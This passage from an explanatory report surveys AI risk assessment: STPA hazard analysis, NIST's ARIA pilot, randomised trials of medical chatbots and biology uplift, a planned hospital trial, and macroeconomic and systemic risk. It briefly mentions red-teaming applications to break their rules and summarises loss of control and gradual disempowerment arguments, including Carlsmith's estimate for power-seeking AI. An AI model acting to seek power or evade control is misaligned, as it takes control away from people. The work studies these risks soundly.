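Expertise is harder to obtain than time. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the company began training staff in 2021 with a class of 40. Even in a two-day course, learners found it difficult to choose the right level of detail for a control structure. A three-day workshop on the whole method filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees liked it but did not go on to analyse their own systems. Beginners also need guidance from an experienced practitioner, and a hospital is unlikely to employ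 one.

### Objections to system-level methods

If a company has found 50 gaps and can afford to fix only five this year, STPA does not show which five are most likely to cause harm. Falzone and Treynor Sloss argue that Google needs to prevent some losses entirely, such as a leak of private data, rather than just make them rare. But a company with that goal still has to decide which possible leak to deal with first.

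Carlucci and colleagues leave the ranking to people inside the developer, who can see records of past incidents. That makes sense for outsiders, who would otherwise have to invent numbers. Insiders can also measure some of the steps. The hospital, for example, could count how often doctors delete a stopped drug from a draft. When a scenario has no data at all, its probability is unknown, and using a different method would only hide that.

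STPA also lacks a rule for when to stop. An analyst can go through every command and every category and still not know how many loss scenarios they have missed. Component methods have the same weakness, since a finished fault tree doesn't show whether a branch is missing.

Two independent teams could get a rough answer with a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists (invented figures), then the estimated total is:

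40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 50 different hazards, so about ten remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If some are hard for every team to find, more than ten remain. Even so, a small overlap between the teams' lists would be a clear sign that the analysis is incomplete. This is another reason for researchers who compare methods to report which hazards appear on more than one list.

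Results also vary with the analyst, and even between one analyst's first and second attempts. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) compares STPA with two other system-level methods on reliability (how consistent people were when they repeated an analysis) and validity (how well their results matched a reference analysis). STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

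McCormack, Read and Hulme got a better result for STPA in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Four analysts each applied a different method to an imaginary workplace, and STPA matched the benchmark best overall, ahead of FRAM and two others. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have come first because its analyst was the best of the four.

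Pooling several people's work seems to help. Dallat, Salmon and Goode's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* found that a related method, Net-HARMS, had high validity when the participants' analyses were pooled. Suppose each analyst has a 40% chance of finding any given hazard (another invented figure). Four independent analysts would together find 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the hazards. But if half the hazards are easy to find (a 70% chance) and half are hard (a 10% chance), the average is still 40% and the four would find only 67%. They would find nearly all the easy hazards and about a third of the hard ones. Pooling also combines everyone's false alarms, which someone then has to sort out.

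Few predictions have been validated, partly because fixing a predicted flaw removes the chance to see what it would have done. Once Google's engineers have fixed a flaw, for example, nobody can find out whether it would have caused an outage. The pilot's count of four incidents relies on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and hindsight makes such judgements easier. The aviation project came closer to a proper test because the analysts did not know about the events used to check their work. A company with many similar services could run a stronger test by applying STPA to a randomly chosen half and comparing outages between the two halves over the next two years.

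Finding more hazards may not prevent accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before many disasters, people knew about the danger and did not act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal might fail in the cold. This problem affects every method in the comparison, but system-level analysts can at least include it in their analysis by checking whether a warning reaches someone with the authority to stop a launch and whether that person has a reason to ignore it.

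### How far AI developers use these methods

As of late 2026, STPA itself is well established. Engineers have used it for years in aviation, cars, rail and defence, and in March 2025 the standards body SAE International published a standard for its use in all industries. One engineer has applied STPA and related methods at Google for five years, according to USENIX's *STPA for Software Workshop*. *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of a Google podcast, describes efforts to make the method more practical for commercial software.

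Those efforts concern the reliability of software services, not whether a general-purpose model is safe to release. The published analyses of advanced AI are mostly demonstrations. Barrett and colleagues used an imaginary intelligence agency, and Carlucci and colleagues used an imaginary developer. Carlucci and colleagues say researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI, and they recommend that developers use it on their own operations. A developer may already do so privately, but outsiders cannot give it credit for an analysis they have not seen.

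Kroll and colleagues say that most AI safety research still aims at better components, for instance by training a model to behave well, adding filters or improving test scores. They also criticise audits and documentation that nobody has shown to reduce harm. This is a broadly fair description of research, but developers do more than test models. The documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected describe access controls, human review and incident reporting, which all lie outside the model. However, those documents mostly lack a published account of how these safeguards work together and who is responsible for keeping them working.

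### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods as an assessor might use them. It lists their typical blind spots, some of which a skilled analyst can avoid.

| Method | Question it answers | Inputs | Output | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | How can each part fail, and what happens then? | List of parts and their functions | Table of failures with scores | Harm that arises when no part has failed |
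| Fault tree analysis | Which combinations of events cause this accident? | A chosen accident and a description of the design | Tree of causes, with a probability if data exist | Branches nobody thought of, and unknown shared causes |
| Probability estimate for a chain of steps | How likely is this scenario? | A scenario, data and expert judgement | Probability or expected loss, with a range | Other paths to the same harm, and links between steps |
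| STPA | Which commands could be unsafe, and why might someone give them? | Losses, a system boundary and a control structure | Unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and safety requirements | How likely each scenario is, and interactions missing from the diagram |
| STECA | Does the plan leave out a duty, a command or feedback? | Written plans, policies and laws | List of gaps and inconsistencies | Differences between the documents and what people do |
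| FRAM | How can ordinary variation in work add up to harm? | Descriptions of the work, ideally from observation | Patterns in which variation spreads from one activity to another | Deliberate sabotage, and how often the patterns occur |

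## Testing the model together with the people who use it

The hazard analysis of the letter assistant predicted that a doctor might approve a draft listing a drug that the ward had stopped, but it did not estimate how often this would happen. To estimate this, researchers have to observe doctors using the assistant and count the errors. They call this sociotechnical evaluation because it measures the technology together with the people and rules around it.

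A test of the model alone can point the wrong way. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two versions of the assistant (the numbers are invented). The older version makes a drug error in 10% of drafts. Its text is clumsy, so doctors read it carefully and catch 70% of the errors. The newer version makes an error in only 6% of drafts, but it writes so smoothly that doctors catch only 40% of them. The shares of signed letters that contain an error are then:

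Older version: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3.0%

Newer version: 0.06 × 0.60 = 3.6%

The newer version would win any comparison of drafts, yet the hospital would send out more wrong letters with it.

### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts safety tests into three layers. Capability tests examine what a system produces, such as how often it gets facts wrong. Human interaction tests examine what happens when people use the system, including whether they believe the false statements. Systemic impact tests look for effects on institutions, the economy or the environment, such as a loss of trust in the news. For the letter assistant, the 6% error rate in drafts is a capability result, and the 3.6% error rate in signed letters is a human interaction result.

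Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind share the system-safety objection to assessing components one at a time, but their own framework divides the assessment into layers. They acknowledge that the layers influence one another, so an assessor with a result from each layer still has to work out how the results fit together. In the hospital, that means measuring how many errors doctors catch in the version they will actually use.

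A review collected every safety evaluation its researchers knew had been applied to a generative system by 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and tests of the other two layers were "rare". Three quarters of the tests examined text. Even on the well-studied problem of how models represent different groups of people, 60 of the 83 tests covered text only. The collection was probably incomplete, and developers may have run tests they never published.

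No newer count by layer appears to exist, but later reviews describe a similar pattern. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), most safety tests score single answers to prompts that researchers wrote. Tests that involve people or longer conversations usually assume a user with bad intentions. The hospital would learn little from them about a tired doctor who wants the letter to be right.

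### NIST's ARIA programme

The US standards agency NIST has also tried to cover ordinary use, through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three kinds of test for each application. In model testing, the application answers a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

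*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST chose three harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious ones. In one, an application has to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, much as it would have to withhold private data. In the others, a meal planner has to respect each user's dietary needs, and a travel guide called Pathfinder must not confidently invent facts.

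Specialists then read the conversations and answered set questions about them, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse. The full pilot report, NIST (2025), gives an example for each task:

| | Travel guide | Television series | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
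| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing columns because each covers a different application and task. Within a column, field testing can reveal more or less danger than the fixed prompts. The travel guide and the television application looked safer with the fixed prompts than in field testing, but the meal planner looked much worse. The meal planner's prompts included a request for hamburgers, "the more raw, the better", and people planning their own meals probably asked for easier things.

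Users are also unreliable judges of some dangers. Answers from the travel guide's field testers produced a risk score of 1.67, while specialists reading the same kind of conversation arrived at 3.06. A traveller may have no way of knowing that a landmark is invented. Specialists also struggled to judge whether an application had broken a rule, and could not decide in 111 of one set of 741 judgements.

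These scores mainly demonstrate the method. *Branching Out* (2025), which describes the scoring, reports that only 19 people took part in the field testing. It cautions against using the scores to rank models because the pilot did not account for measurement uncertainty. NIST has since concentrated on guidance. In August it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a more general method for designing such assessments, and it lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations dated 18 September 2026. Some results may also be missing from the public record, since The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an ARIA red-teaming exercise whose findings were never published.

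### Medical advice from chatbots

A randomised trial can measure what the AI adds because it includes a group of people doing the same tasks without AI, and ARIA's pilot had no such group.

Researchers at the University of Oxford ran such a trial on medical advice. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and decided the right response to each. The researchers first gave the scenarios to three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%.

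The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain. Some used a language model, while a control group used other sources, such as an online search or their own judgement (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). People using the models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

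The models scored 94.9% when given a complete description written by a doctor, but a patient depends on how well they do with whatever a worried person types. An assessor who put the 94.9% into a chain of probabilities would therefore be using the wrong rate.

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. People often left out important details, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Two users had the same scenario, bleeding on the brain. One reported the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly sent that user to hospital. The other reported a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a dark room. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from the user, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. A product for the public has to work with the descriptions that the public gives, even though a developer might object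 that it cannot be responsible for users' mistakes.

The trial is good evidence that scores on medical questions greatly overstate how much these three models help untrained people. It is weaker evidence about real patients, who know their own symptoms and have more reason to keep asking. The trial also tested old models. OpenAI told CNA that it had retired its model used in the trial, and that its own data showed newer models making far fewer mistakes. That may well be true, but if the data come only from scoring the models' answers, they don't show whether people now make better decisions.

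The result also doesn't transfer to the letter assistant. A hospital doctor is trained, and the software supplies the details from the patient's record, so incomplete descriptions are less of a problem. The doctor is more likely to make a mistake by trusting a draft because it reads well.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives someone "uplift". Models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but these tests involve no laboratory work.

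Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only.

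The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it was likely to find "no significant difference" even if AI helped a good deal.

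Other results suggest that language models may have helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models completed 21 of them at a higher rate. The researchers combined evidence from all the tasks and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

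How participants used the models may explain part of the gap between the written tests and the laboratory results. Beginners often cannot tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Of the participants with language models, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

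A regulator can conclude from the trial that a model's high score on a biology test is a poor measure of what a beginner can do at the bench with its help, but not that AI gives beginners no help. The trial also provides little evidence about people with training, who can recognise and correct a bad answer. The models that participants used for most of the trial were well over a year old by October 2026, and the results do not set an upper limit on the danger from newer systems. Hong and colleagues advise against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

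### Planning a trial of the letter assistant

Methods for such trials are still developing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, aims to set standards for measuring how AI affects human performance. But the hospital could plan a useful trial with methods already used in medicine.

The trial needs a comparison group, because doctors make mistakes in letters without AI too. If the hospital is deciding whether to adopt the assistant, it should compare doctors who use it with doctors who write letters the usual way. If it is deciding whether to accept an update, it should compare doctors who get the update with doctors who keep the old version. The hospital should randomise doctors rather than individual letters, since a doctor who used the assistant for half her letters might carry habits she picked up from it into the rest. The trial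 also has to run for weeks, so that doctors have time to start trusting the drafts.

The main outcome could be whether a letter misstates a drug or dose when the doctor signs it. A pharmacist would compare each signed letter with the prescribing record before it leaves the hospital and correct any error, which also protects the patients in the trial. Doctors who know about this check may read less carefully, so letters from both groups need to be checked. Even then, the error rates may be higher than normal.

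The pharmacists should not know which letters involved the assistant. In the laboratory trial, couriers mixed samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. The hospital would have to go further and show pharmacists only the list of drugs from each letter, because the letter's style could reveal whether the assistant was involved.

The hospital should also count every patient who goes home, including those whose letter never went out. Otherwise the assistant would look safer if doctors gave up on the hardest letters. Hong and colleagues likewise counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished.

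The trial could lead the hospital to approve an assistant that makes letters worse, which injures patients, or to reject one that does no harm, which wastes a useful product. An ordinary trial tests for a difference, so a very small one would nearly always find nothing and seem to show that the assistant is safe. A non-inferiority trial is safer. The hospital decides beforehand how large an increase in errors it could tolerate, and approves the assistant only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below that limit, so a trial that is too small usually ends without approval.

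Suppose doctors misstate a drug in 4% of the letters they write themselves, and the hospital sets the limit at 2 percentage points (both figures are invented). If p is the usual error rate and d the limit, the number of letters needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Using 1.96 gives an assistant that is 2 points worse a 2.5% chance of approval, and using 1.28 gives an assistant that makes no difference a 90% chance. With p = 0.04 and d = 0.02, n is about 2,020.

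That would be enough if the letters were independent, but a careless doctor's letters tend to share the same faults. The hospital can correct for this as it would for models that make the same mistakes. If each doctor signs 50 letters and the correlation between errors in one doctor's letters is 0.02 (also invented), the hospital has to multiply the number of letters by 1 + (49 × 0.02), or 1.98. Each group then needs about 4,000 letters from 80 doctors, so the two groups together need about 8,000, or two months' output for a hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year.

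A stricter limit of 1 percentage point would require the equivalent of about 8,060 independent letters in each group. With a correlation of 0.02, 80 doctors can't provide more than the equivalent of 80 / 0.02 = 4,000, however many letters they sign. The hospital would have to recruit more doctors, probably from other hospitals.

No realistic trial could measure injuries directly. If wrong letters injure one patient in every 50,000, as in an earlier invented example, a conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate would need about 1.6 million letters per group. The hospital would take more than 60 years to send that many, so it has to infer injuries from errors. This assumes that an error is equally dangerous whatever its source, which may be false, because a language model's errors could be more plausible and harder for a family doctor to notice. The pharmacists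 could partly check this by also recording how serious and how obvious each error is.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model, because whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and how. For example, a hospital might ask a model for a polite letter inviting a patient to confirm her address and date of birth, and an impostor might ask for the same letter to begin a fraud. Because the request is identical in both cases, no test of the model's answer could distinguish them, and training the model to refuse would also prevent the hospital from getting its letter.

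An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of the criticisms of regulating models compelling, though it does not try to settle the dispute. It argues that making each component less hazardous may not reduce harm, using the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina as a comparison. The government responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood control system. But depleted public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and a stronger levee does not fix those problems. The essay recommends that organisations using AI assess their own uses, and that outside experts help decide where to intervene.

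Defenders of testing models on their own reply that an assessor has reason to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, even without knowing who will ask it to. Also, a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back, so evidence from actual use would arrive too late.

Both trials are evidence against inferring danger directly from a test score, since the models scored well but the people using them gained little or nothing measurable. A low score is more reassuring, because if skilled testers try hard and cannot get useful instructions out of a model, a beginner probably cannot either. Even then, a person may supply what the model lacks, such as hands-on lab skills, and a trained biologist might get further with a mediocre model than either would alone.

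The two sides partly answer different questions. A developer can use capability tests to judge whether a model needs tighter safeguards before release, but those tests are not enough for a hospital to judge whether its letters are safe, because most of that risk depends on how doctors read the drafts.

### Cost, delay and outdated models

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The researchers gave participants access to new models during the trial, adding OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. This kept the trial closer to current technology, but it means the result describes a changing mixture of models. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by using locked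 software.

The hospital could lock its version too, if the developer agrees to keep it available. Otherwise, after an update, it might save time by testing only the new version's drafts, which takes days, and reusing its earlier count of how many errors doctors caught. This is risky because the older and newer versions in this section's first example differed both in how many errors they made and in how many errors doctors caught. The hospital would at least need to have some doctors check drafts from the new version.

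A permanent comparison group would be more reliable. The hospital could have a small, randomly chosen share of its doctors write letters without the assistant, and choose a new group every few months. Pharmacists would keep checking a sample of letters from both groups. The hospital would lose some of the time the assistant saves, but it could measure each new version without organising another trial. Doctors would also stay in practice at writing letters themselves, in case the hospital ever had to switch the assistant off.

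## Assessing effects on whole sectors and on society

A country can't keep part of its economy away from AI to measure the effect, as a hospital can by having some of its doctors write letters without an AI assistant and comparing the results. To estimate the effect on a whole sector or society, researchers have to build it up from smaller measurements or look for it in statistics that many other things influence.

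### Adding up savings on tasks

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate of the first kind, published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He treated the American economy as a collection of tasks and multiplied four numbers to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

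| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years | 23% |
| Average saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% |
| Labour's share of the cost of the tasks | 53.5% |

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

AI would therefore raise productivity by about 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.53% because the evidence on savings came mostly from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. Some of the inputs are rough. The 27% is the average of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, and the 23% comes from a study of image recognition.

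The multiplication rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When one producer becomes slightly more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that gain times the producer's sales divided by GDP. The effects of several producers add up:

change in total productivity ≈ Σ (sales of producer i / GDP) × (productivity gain of producer i)

David Baqaee explains the theorem in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021). If the economy is perfectly competitive and the change is small, nothing else matters, not even how complicated the supply chains are or how easily customers can switch. Competitive firms pay for an input what it adds to their output, so a producer's sales already measure how much everyone else depends on it.

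Baqaee also shows where this becomes implausible. The American electricity industry and Walmart each have sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so the formula gives the same result for both. That may be right for a tiny change, but if a third of the power supply failed, the damage would surely be far greater than if a third of Walmart's shops closed.

Results also depend heavily on the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses newer experimental results in the same kind of calculation, with an average productivity boost of 175% instead of 27%, and arrives at about 20% over a decade. That is thirty times Acemoglu's figure, but the larger boost explains only part of the difference, since changing that number alone in his calculation gives about 4.3%. Even this is too high if the 175% means that people produce 2.75 times as much per hour. The labour cost of each unit then falls by 64%,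 not 175%, and with that saving Acemoglu's calculation gives about 1.6%.

### Why gains can come to less than their sum

Software is a good place to check whether savings on tasks reach the final product, because developers record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first completes lines of code, the second writes code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on a task. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three.

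| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The first row partly reflects AI's tendency to write a lot of code, but the decline continues through stages where length matters less. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to a bottleneck, because people still have to review the changes and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Above 1, production could continue with almost none of one of them.

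A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Suppose AI's part and the human part start out equally important (an invented assumption) and the human part stays fixed. If AI's part grows to *a* times its old level, final output becomes:

Y = (0.5 × a⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

| Change in AI's part | Result from adding up | Result with the bottleneck |
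|---|---|---|
| It doubles | +50% | +21% |
| It grows without limit | No limit | +26% |
| It halves | −25% | −39% |

The last row matters most for safety. The dependence that limits the gains from AI also makes its failures more harmful than adding up would suggest. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) found that allowing for this effect in energy almost tripled their estimate of how much the 1970s oil shocks reduced world output. Likewise, a hospital that has reorganised its discharges around the letter assistant could lose far more in a week without it than the time its doctors spend typing.

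A bottleneck such as pre-release review may also be a safeguard. Managers who notice that review is delaying releases have a reason to shorten it, and the productivity figures would then improve whether or not the reviewers had been catching anything important.

The GitHub study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because developers chose when to adopt the tools, although Demirer and colleagues matched them with similar developers and ran placebo tests. One randomised trial, which they cite, found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. The GitHub study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. But the same pattern appears outside software. According to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), Danish administrative records show only small effects of chatbots on earnings and hours, despite large gains in experiments on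 single tasks.

### Why gains can come to more than their sum

Electric motors show the opposite error, since redesigned factories brought gains far beyond the savings on power. David (1990) records that motors took roughly two decades from 1899 to provide half of the mechanical drive in American factories. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. Larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and moved from multistory to single-story buildings. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory.

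Suppose an economist in 1900 had estimated the benefit of electric motors from the tasks they affected. If power made up 5% of a factory's costs and motors cut that by a fifth (invented figures), the estimated saving would be 1% of total costs. That would have been about right for an owner who only replaced the engine. It would have missed the cheaper buildings and the easier movement of materials, because nobody would have listed either as a task that motors affected.

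Acemoglu excludes such cases by stating that his formula applies so long as AI works through savings on individual tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this leaves out the most important effects, above all faster research. Theory doesn't settle how large those effects would be. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews work in which the research steps that are hardest to improve limit the whole process. It also reviews a model in which growth explodes despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. An estimate like Acemoglu's could also be nearly right over ten years but badly wrong over thirty, since factories took decades to change.

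### Two meanings of systemic risk

Harms can also combine to do more damage than they would separately, and people often call the result systemic risk. The term has two main meanings in AI policy, and a developer can address one kind of systemic risk while ignoring the other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The third group covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes systemic risks as broader societal risks that come from deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models", and notes that the EU AI Act uses the term differently.

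*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that a systemic risk under the EU AI Act must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A code of practice that developers can sign specifies four systemic risks.

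| | International AI Safety Report | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Wide use of AI in society | Capabilities of the most advanced models |
| Main examples | Lost jobs, weaker human autonomy | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |

The two lists hardly overlap. Bengio and colleagues put cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. If junior doctors across a country lost the ability to summarise a case because software did it for them, that would be a systemic risk in the first sense. It probably wouldn't be one under the Act, since an older and cheaper model could have the same effect.

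Hacker and colleagues think the Act's definition is a mistake. In finance, where the idea developed, systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system rather than of its individual parts, so tying it to one model's abilities reverses the meaning. The definition also means that a model can stop counting as one of the most advanced when a rival releases a better one, even though its own users and dangers haven't changed. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to put duties only on the largest developers, but want the law to separate that choice from the definition of the risk.

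### Whether safe models make a safe society

A position paper from 2026, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, argues that testing models cannot rule out systemic risks in the first sense. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. A society governs itself by working out what its members want and acting on it through institutions.
2. Widespread use of general-purpose AI increases the scale, speed and opacity of what institutions do, and does so disproportionately.
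3. This makes the institutions work less well.
4. The damage comes from many uses together, so no single output has to be harmful.

A society could therefore become less able to govern itself even if every model it uses passes its tests. The paper adds that this can happen with current AI, even where AI assists people rather than replacing them.

One of its examples is a government agency that receives more letters than it can read. Suppose a planning office gets 1,000 objections a month and can read 1,200 (the figures are invented). Residents then start writing with a language model, and the office gets 3,000. Each month 1,800 letters go unread, and testing the model's letters would not reveal this problem because every letter is polite and accurate.

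But the office could also use AI to read the letters, and might then serve residents better than before. The argument therefore depends on the word "disproportionately" in the second step, and whether AI helps the senders more than the readers has to be measured. The paper's other examples support the conclusion less well. It warns that AI can reduce public debate to artificial agreement, but a tester could add unusual objections to the letters and check whether the office's software drops them from its summaries. It also warns of concentrated control over infrastructure, which competition authorities can investigate by counting suppliers.

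*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes a hiring tool that met technical standards but ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. Terren blames past hiring decisions and weak oversight by the employer. If the title means that safe models don't guarantee safe outcomes, it is hard to dispute, since one convincing case is enough to support it. But one case doesn't show how large the risk is, or that better model tests would be useless. A tester could have found this fault by submitting the same application twice with only the college changed.

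*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the worry to the survival of human control. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use it, even if their leaders dislike where this is heading.
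4. As institutions need people less, people will lose influence over them, and a loss in one area will weaken their position in others. For example, a company with few employees could use its wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
5. People may eventually be unable to reverse the process.

No step requires an AI system to disobey anyone, so Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only AI that seeks power, leaves this path out.

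The first premise is partly true. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and many are unresponsive. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. Rich countries also pay pensions to people whose labour they no longer need. Laws and votes can therefore protect people who have little economic power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and voters on whom the state still depends, whereas AI might remove that dependence for everybody.

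### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a new ability, building products with it and changing how organisations work. The last depends on how quickly people and institutions can change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control and time for laws, professions and habits to adapt.

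The software bottleneck and the Danish records support this view. AI's rapid uptake is some evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But people can ask a chatbot for help without reorganizing their work, much as a factory could install one large motor without being rebuilt.

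Slow adoption eases the first worry more than the second. A planning office that has ten years to adjust can probably find a way to handle more letters. Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on speed, because each step may look sensible to the people who take it. More time helps only if somebody notices the change and still has the power and motive to resist it.

The disagreement depends largely on whether AI will continue to need people. With an elasticity of 0.25, human effort limits output however good AI becomes, so people who supply that effort should retain some bargaining power. An elasticity above 1 would remove that limit. The existing estimate supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it covers one industry and tools from 2022 to 2026. Researchers could repeat the estimate every few years, and a steady rise in the elasticity would be evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' second premise.

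### Causal loops and simulations

An analyst can study such processes before they finish by drawing a causal-loop diagram. The analyst writes down quantities that change, such as wages and sales, and connects them with arrows that show whether a rise in one raises or lowers the next. Following the arrows around a loop shows whether it reinforces or counteracts a change.

Suppose firms replace some workers with AI and pay $100 million less in wages. The workers spend $80 million less, and the firms that lose those sales cut another $40 million in wages (all invented). Each round is 0.4 times the size of the one before, so the total loss of wages is:

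100 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ $167 million

If each round were 0.8 times the last, the total would be $500 million, but if each were as large as the last, the total would grow without limit. A diagram can't show which ratio is right, and counteracting loops, such as falling prices that let people buy more, could reverse the result. Analysts therefore turn diagrams into simulations with measured quantities.

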